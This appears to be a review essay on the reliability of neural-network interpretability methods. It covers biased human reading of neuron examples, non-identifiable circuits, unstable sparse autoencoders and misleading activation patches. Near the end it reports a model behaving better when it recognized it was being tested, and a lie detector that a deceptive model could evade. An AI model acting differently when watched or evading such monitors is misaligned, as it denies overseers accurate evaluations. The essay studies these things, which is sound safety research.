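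This last result may not apply to the neurons in the dispute over language models. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the word "neuron" for each of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs. No function like the ReLU acts on each of these numbers separately, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to have its own meaning. The result would be more damaging if it also held for the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied.

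Most of the illusion came from real patterns in the sentences. The top sentences for neuron 221 were in fact about songs, or did begin with dates. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the collections occupied largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and that similar sentences lay close together within each region. Suppose the Quora questions about songs form a cluster at the edge of their region. Any direction that points toward that edge will then have questions about songs as its top examples, even if activation along that direction is unrelated to songs in general.

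The researchers did find some more general directions. For about 2 percent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections. Someone reading the top sentences would probably miss these patterns, because each sentence has many other properties and the word may be as ordinary as "can" or "is".

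### Charts that invite a story

People may also bring their beliefs about the world to a picture. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists who used charts to examine a model that predicted income from census records. The model was not a neural network, but the charts had a similar purpose to a heat map. They showed how much facts such as age or education contributed to a prediction.

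The researchers planted errors in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, which created a spike at 38 in the charts. Only four of the 11 people they observed questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, though they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

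Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists, randomly assigning each to see either the correct charts or charts with rearranged labels that made the least important facts appear the most important. People who saw the wrong labels were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing as the others to put it into use, and few in either group voiced suspicion. One participant who saw the wrong labels explained that a white, married, college-educated person in full-time work would have a high income, "which makes actual sense".

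Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people's interpretations come from their prior beliefs. The participant's story came from what he or she already believed about income, even though the chart had the wrong labels. However, the researchers varied the picture, not the belief. To measure the effect of belief, they would have had to give people different expectations about income and then show them the same chart.

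Some of the overconfidence may have come from lack of effort. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people with experience in machine learning to answer questions about a dataset and a model. Those with explanatory charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. The researchers had hoped interactive tools would make people think harder, but the tools did not solve the problem. The researchers think people stop once they have an answer that seems good enough. People could do this without being attached to any theory, and the remedy would be to require a prediction or a check before they accept an interpretation.

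### Radiologists and the gorilla

Experts can also miss something easy to see. In 2013, the psychologist Trafton Drew and his colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a nodule, into one of the scans. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

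Psychologists call this failure of attention inattentional blindness. The study does not show that a theory caused it. The radiologists were looking for nodules because the researchers had asked them to, and presumably no belief about lungs kept them from seeing the gorilla. They would also have agreed that it was there as soon as someone pointed to it. The effect can still have serious consequences. Orenstein, in *Radiology Today*, describes a later study by Drew's group in which experienced radiologists looking for one abnormality completely missed another.

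Expertise does not seem to help people much in noticing unexpected objects. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56 percent of experts missed the unexpected object, compared with 62 percent of novices. The studies were small enough that the true difference could be zero or even favor the novices. In Robson and Tangen (2023), *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint. Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of skill, because the gorilla was mostly irrelevant to matching the prints and the analysts had learned to ignore irrelevant details.

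The same habit could mislead someone reading a neuron's top examples. A researcher who expects neurons to detect objects will look for cats and cars, and may overlook a shape the two share. This could partly explain why nobody reported a V in the pictures of 4e:55 in 2020. But pointing out the V doesn't settle that dispute the way pointing out the gorilla would, because people can agree that the V is there and still disagree about whether the neuron responds to it.

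### Seventy teams, one dataset

Researchers may also reach different conclusions because they process the same data differently. In the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (2020), 70 teams analyzed one set of brain scans. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the scans came from 108 people who performed one of two versions of a task involving risky decisions. Each team answered the same nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task.

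No two teams analyzed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably. Answers differed even among teams whose brain maps were very similar before they decided which activity was significant. Suppose one team gives a region a score of 3.2 and another gives it 3.0. If both require 3.1, the first will answer yes and the second no, though their maps are almost identical. When the organizers combined the maps from 64 of the teams, they found significant agreement about which regions were active, so the teams' maps differed less than their yes-or-no answers suggested.

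The study is strong evidence that reasonable choices of analysis can change a conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that prior theory can, because the organizers did not assign the teams different theories or measure whether a team's expectations influenced its choices. They ran a market in which researchers bet on the results, and the bettors were too optimistic about how many teams would find significant activity. But this does not show that optimism changed anyone's analysis. Experience may matter too, according to *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a 2025 study of a method that measures brain activity with infrared light.

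The dispute over whether Othello-GPT represents its board linearly also came from a choice of analysis, and researchers could settle it by trying both sets of labels for the discs. A study with many teams could compare such choices systematically for a language model. Each team would receive the same activations and questions, and would report its intermediate measurements as well as its conclusions, so that others could see where the teams diverged.

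### Language models as readers

Studies with human readers are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could build an automatic measure of how easy a neuron is for people to read. They also tried two simple measures, whether a neuron's activation was concentrated in one part of the image and how rarely the neuron was active, but neither reliably predicted which neurons people found easy.

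Researchers now often have a language model read the pictures. The best recent evidence that this works comes from the 2026 study by Tigges and colleagues, where the descriptions predicted how neurons would behave on new text. But in 2025 Heap and colleagues found that such descriptions can score about as well for random networks. Similarly, the annotators of BERT found real patterns along random directions.

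Neither study tested whether language models share human readers' biases, but there are reasons to suspect that they do. The models learned from text people wrote, so they may favor concepts people have words for. Also, asking a model what a set of examples has in common implies that they share something. Researchers could test for these biases by giving a model the random sets of sentences from the BERT study and allowing it to answer that there is no pattern. If the model also reported patterns in about half of them, its agreement with a human reader would be weak evidence that a pattern was real.

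### Assigning a theory at random

These studies show that readers find patterns in random examples, accept charts too easily and miss things they aren't looking for. None of them randomly assigned interpretability researchers a theory before showing them the same picture, so they don't measure how much a belief in superposition changes what someone sees in a neuron. Cammarata's change of mind isn't enough to measure this either, because both his theory and his images of 4e:55 changed between 2020 and 2026, and we can't tell which led to his new interpretation.

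Researchers could build neurons with known functions, some that detect one abstract shape and others that respond to unrelated objects. They would tell one group of participants that neurons often respond to unrelated features, tell another that apparently unrelated examples usually share a theme, and tell a third nothing. All three groups would see the same images, describe each neuron and predict its response to test images such as a plain V.

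Suppose 70 percent of the first group, but only 20 percent of the second, called a neuron a mixture when it really detects a V. The theory would then have strongly affected their descriptions. If both groups still made the same predictions about the plain V, they would disagree mainly about what to call the neuron. If their predictions also differed, the theory would have changed what they expected the neuron to do, and the network's actual response would show which group was right.

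A few sentences of instruction might have much less effect than years of work on a theory, so a small difference would not show that experienced researchers are unbiased. The experimenters could also recruit people who already favor one theory or the other, though these people would differ in other ways too. Language models would be easier to test, since a researcher can give the same model each theory with identical examples and compare the descriptions it writes.

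## Mathematical results: how many explanations fit one network

Mathematicians call an explanation identifiable from a given kind of data if it is the only explanation of its kind that fits. Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. They could be 6 and 4, or 7 and 3, so the sum doesn't identify them. We could identify them by measuring something else, such as their difference. We could also assume that they are equal, but then our answer would be right only if the assumption were true.

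Researchers have found that, in most cases, the usual data do not identify a network's axes, circuits, features or algorithms without an added assumption or a further measurement.

### Rotating the axes

Suppose a layer of two neurons has activations h = (3, 4), and the next step applies weights W = (2, 1) to them. It computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. A rotation R that moves each point (a, b) to (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b) changes the activations to (5, 0) and the weights to (2, −1). With both rotated, the next step computes 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10, as before.

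This works for every input and every rotation because Wh = (WRᵀ)(Rh), where Rᵀ undoes the rotation R. If the layer only adds up weighted inputs, we can also build the rotation into its own weights. This gives a second network that has the same output as the first for every input.

A picture of a single axis would look different in the two networks. In the first network, an input at (3, 4) activates both neurons and an input at (0, 9) activates only the second. In the rotated network, the first input is at (5, 0) and activates only one neuron, while the second is at (7.2, 5.4) and activates both. We could not determine which pair of axes is the real one by testing the network's outputs.

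Rotation preserves distances, so it would keep clusters and rings intact. Other changes can distort distances without changing the output. For example, doubling the first activation and halving its weight gives activations of (6, 4), weights of (1, 1) and the same output of 10, but it would turn a circle in the original plot into an ellipse.

A function like the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, removes the freedom to rotate. Suppose the two neurons' sums are −2 and 9. The ReLU turns them into (0, 9). If we rotate first, the sums become (6, 7), and the ReLU leaves them unchanged because both are positive. Rotating back gives (−2, 9) instead of (0, 9), so the rotated network computes a different function.

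Some freedom remains even then. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that we can reorder the neurons, or multiply a ReLU neuron's sum by a positive number and divide its output by the same number. Neither change mixes one neuron with another, so each neuron's top examples stay the same.

The ReLU is therefore a reason to look at neurons, but it doesn't prove that they are the units that carry meaning. The next layer can still use any mixture of them, for example with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two neurons. Similarly, English has a fixed alphabet whose letters can't be blended without changing the text, but most of the meaning is in the words.

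### Tens of thousands of explanations for six neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the field's own tests if someone checked every candidate. They used networks small enough to make this nearly possible. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

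They began by looking for circuits, as many interpretability researchers do. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, checked whether what remained still computed XOR, and found 85 circuits that did so perfectly.

They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.2 as "on", but "A and B" if we count only values above 0.8. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

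Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR has several formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas. For each, they looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed every test, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

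As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labeled circuit.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is one connection that does nothing. The more troubling result is that two different formulas passed a strict causal test. XOR is also unusually easy to explain in many ways, since it has only four possible inputs. When the researchers trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. The clock and the pizza were easier to separate partly because their formulas gave different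 scores for thousands of pairs of numbers.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is limited evidence about large networks. But the problem got worse as networks grew in these experiments, and nobody has shown that it goes away with further growth.

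### Autoencoders that learn different features

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model, but researchers can run the same method twice and compare the results. A sparse autoencoder, for example, starts training from random weights. If the model has one true list of features and the method finds it, the result should be the same whatever the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in these starting weights. They paired each feature from one with a feature from the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two directions that detect the feature had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical, and the two that write it back did too. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Smaller ones trained on Pythia-160M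 shared 42 percent.

Many of the unshared features seemed meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description was a good predictor of where it would be active. The closest available match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages.

Two autoencoders could overlap by 30 percent even if there were a true list of features. If a model had 100 real features and each autoencoder found a random 30 of them, two autoencoders would share about nine, or 30 percent of each list. But further runs should then find the missing features. With an overlap of 42 percent, the chance that eight other runs would all miss a given feature is 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, and about 35 percent of the features in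 each appeared in none of the other eight. Either some real features are much harder to find than others, or many of the features are products of a particular training run.

Paulo and Belrose favor something like the second view. They describe an autoencoder as one useful way to divide up the activation space. Suppose an autoencoder has three entries left for animals. One training run might use them for pets, farm animals and wild animals, and another for mammals, birds and fish. Both would describe the activations about equally well.

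Agreement improved with longer training and with an older design that penalizes total activity instead of fixing the number of active entries. Earlier studies using this design with fewer features found that more than 90 percent of the features were shared. Another group trained two autoencoders together to increase their agreement. A more recent design, the archetypal autoencoder, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites, ties each direction to averages of real activations to improve stability in large vision models.

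A method that finds the one true list must return the same list every time, but a method can do that and still be wrong. One that always returned the network's neurons would be perfectly consistent, even if those weren't the true features. Two autoencoders pushed to agree might settle on the same arbitrary division of the animals. To find out whether the stable methods are also more accurate, researchers would need to test them on planted features, as Korznikov and colleagues did with ordinary autoencoders. Researchers also can't assume that two autoencoders that do the same job contain the same features, a point that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes in its subtitle.

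### When a successful intervention misleads

Interventions seem to offer a way to choose between rival explanations, since they test what a part of the network does. The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as in the example of the capitals of France and Italy.

Researchers often want to patch a single direction instead of a whole layer. They measure how far the activations from two inputs extend along that direction, then change that amount in one to match the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden neurons.

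The network copies its input. For an input of x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The first neuron varies with the input but can't affect the output, because its output weight is 0. The second has a nonzero output weight but is always 0. Only the third varies with the input and affects the output. Suppose we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5.

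| What we patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixture changes the output just as patching the third neuron does. The first neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the second neuron, which then changes the output. The second neuron never affects the output in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

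Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give something to an unnamed person, the model fills in "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model tracks the order of the names, and one layer of neurons seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues searched that layer for a direction that would make the model act as if the order had changed. They also searched the residual stream just after it, where they expected to find the real signal. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name was removed by patching along each direction. A score above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

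| What they patched | In the layer of neurons | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 47 percent | 141 percent |
| The same direction, minus the part they judged unable to affect the answer | 14 percent | 128 percent |
| All the activations | −8 percent | 124 percent |

The last row is the most convincing. If the layer of neurons held the order of the names, replacing all of its activations should have had a large effect, but doing so slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, replacing only the direction and replacing all the activations gave similar results. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect in the neurons after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Such directions are probably easy to find, because the layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions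 have no effect on the output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended the search method, which several of them had developed. They rejected the word "illusion" and argued that the directions reflect how the network spreads information across its neurons.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, they took the third neuron's direction and removed the part that can't affect the output. Patching what was left gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third neuron would count as an illusion under the test. This result depends on leaving that direction shorter than before. If we restore its length to 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. But the same treatment also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory mixture. The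 test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this small network, and Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it there. The comparison with patching the whole layer in GPT-2 doesn't have this weakness.

Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that, in their example, the choice of axes determines which direction counts as real. The example has no ReLU, so one can rotate its hidden layer until the mixture takes over the third neuron's role. They argue that doing the same in GPT-2 would mean mixing activations from different parts of the model, which is much harder to justify.

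Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in GPT-2's neurons changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time. They consider this equivalent to finding nothing, and report scores of around 85 percent in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

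Much of the dispute is about what a successful patch shows. It is direct evidence that changing a direction shifts the model's answer, but it isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that direction. To support that second claim, a researcher should at least patch the whole layer as well.

### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

The patches so far changed activations along straight directions. But a network might store a value in a more complicated way, as the curves in some activation plots suggest. To allow for this, a researcher could use a more flexible map to translate the activations into an algorithm's values, change one of those values and translate back.

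Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between algorithm and network can take any form, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. The match will pass every test that patches in values from other inputs. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that each layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

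If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. Suppose four inputs give a neuron activations of 0.13, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.92. An unrestricted map can use a table to turn 0.41 back into the second input, compute what the algorithm would do with that input, and then pick an activation that leads to the right output. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct.

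The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used the task with Mary and John and a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. In a 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A perfect match was therefore no evidence that the model had learned the algorithm.

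Flexible maps also erased findings about where a network performs a computation. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, rotations found the results of the comparisons much more easily in the early layers than in the third. A flexible map found them about equally well in every layer.

Restricting the map makes the test informative again. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the match improved roughly as the model's performance did and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But this restriction assumes that the network stores values along straight directions, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Even with rotations, the match sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotations themselves may have produced part of it.

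Another restriction is to test the map on new material. The flexible map failed when tested on names that had not appeared in training. A map that had found a real signal for the order of the names should also work for new names such as Priya and Tom, but a table of serial numbers has no entries for them. Testing on new material is a better safeguard because it assumes less about how the network stores information.

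Testing on new material isn't a complete safeguard, though, because a direction can work there and still act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues found that their direction in GPT-2's neurons still had its effect on new names, objects and sentence patterns. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how flexible a map should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

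### Uniqueness, several explanations, or use

Researchers disagree about what to do when several explanations pass the same tests. Some want stricter tests until only one is left. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, hold that each network has a single ideal explanation. The obvious way to find it is to choose the simplest candidate, but Méloux, Portet and their colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a circuit in favor of a completely different one. A preference for simplicity also can't separate two explanations that are mirror images of each other and equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's activations, and that anyone who leaves some out should show that they have no effect.

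In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues recommend restricting the explanations available to a flexible method, such as a probe or an autoencoder, when it can fit the data in many ways. When several pathways in a network could each produce the behavior, they recommend more varied interventions. They also point out that asking fewer questions can't reduce the number of explanations that fit, because any explanation that answers every question in a list also answers every question in a shortened version of it.

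One can also accept that several explanations are valid. Physicists use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, whichever is more convenient, because the two describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. Similarly, the dead-salmon paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit instead of picking one. For example, if all 85 circuits for XOR contained a particular neuron, we could be confident that the network needs it, even without knowing which circuit is right.

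Having several explanations of one network is less acceptable to someone who needs a complete list of its features. Some researchers hoped to prove that a model will never lie by finding all of its features and checking the ones related to deception. If two autoencoders share only 30 percent of their features, one may contain a deception feature that the other lacks.

The Google DeepMind team has given up on complete reverse-engineering and judges its work by what it can predict or do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks progress toward the real aim. To test understanding, for example, a researcher might predict the effect of an intervention and then try it.

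Their experience with sparse autoencoders is the best argument for this approach. They spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, largely measuring how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from a few active features, and found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar data. This was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

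They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behavior in the company's existing tests but often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The researchers could use the direction without knowing whether it was the only correct way to describe the model's awareness of tests.

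But using a direction to change a model's behavior doesn't identify a single explanation for the change. The DeepMind team notes that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehavior, so that subtracting it caused the misbehavior instead of revealing it. Both explanations fit the rise to 8 percent. The team doubts that this happened but considers it an important possibility to check. One check would be to subtract the direction in situations that the model already takes to be real. If misbehavior rose there too, subtracting the direction probably did more than hide the test from the model.

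*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the DeepMind team's position, objects that research judged against simpler methods survives because it scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. The danger is real, and the team itself gives an example. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a test but fail on a model that plans its deception less openly. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could pass the test without achieving the real aim, which requires some theory of what the detector responds to.
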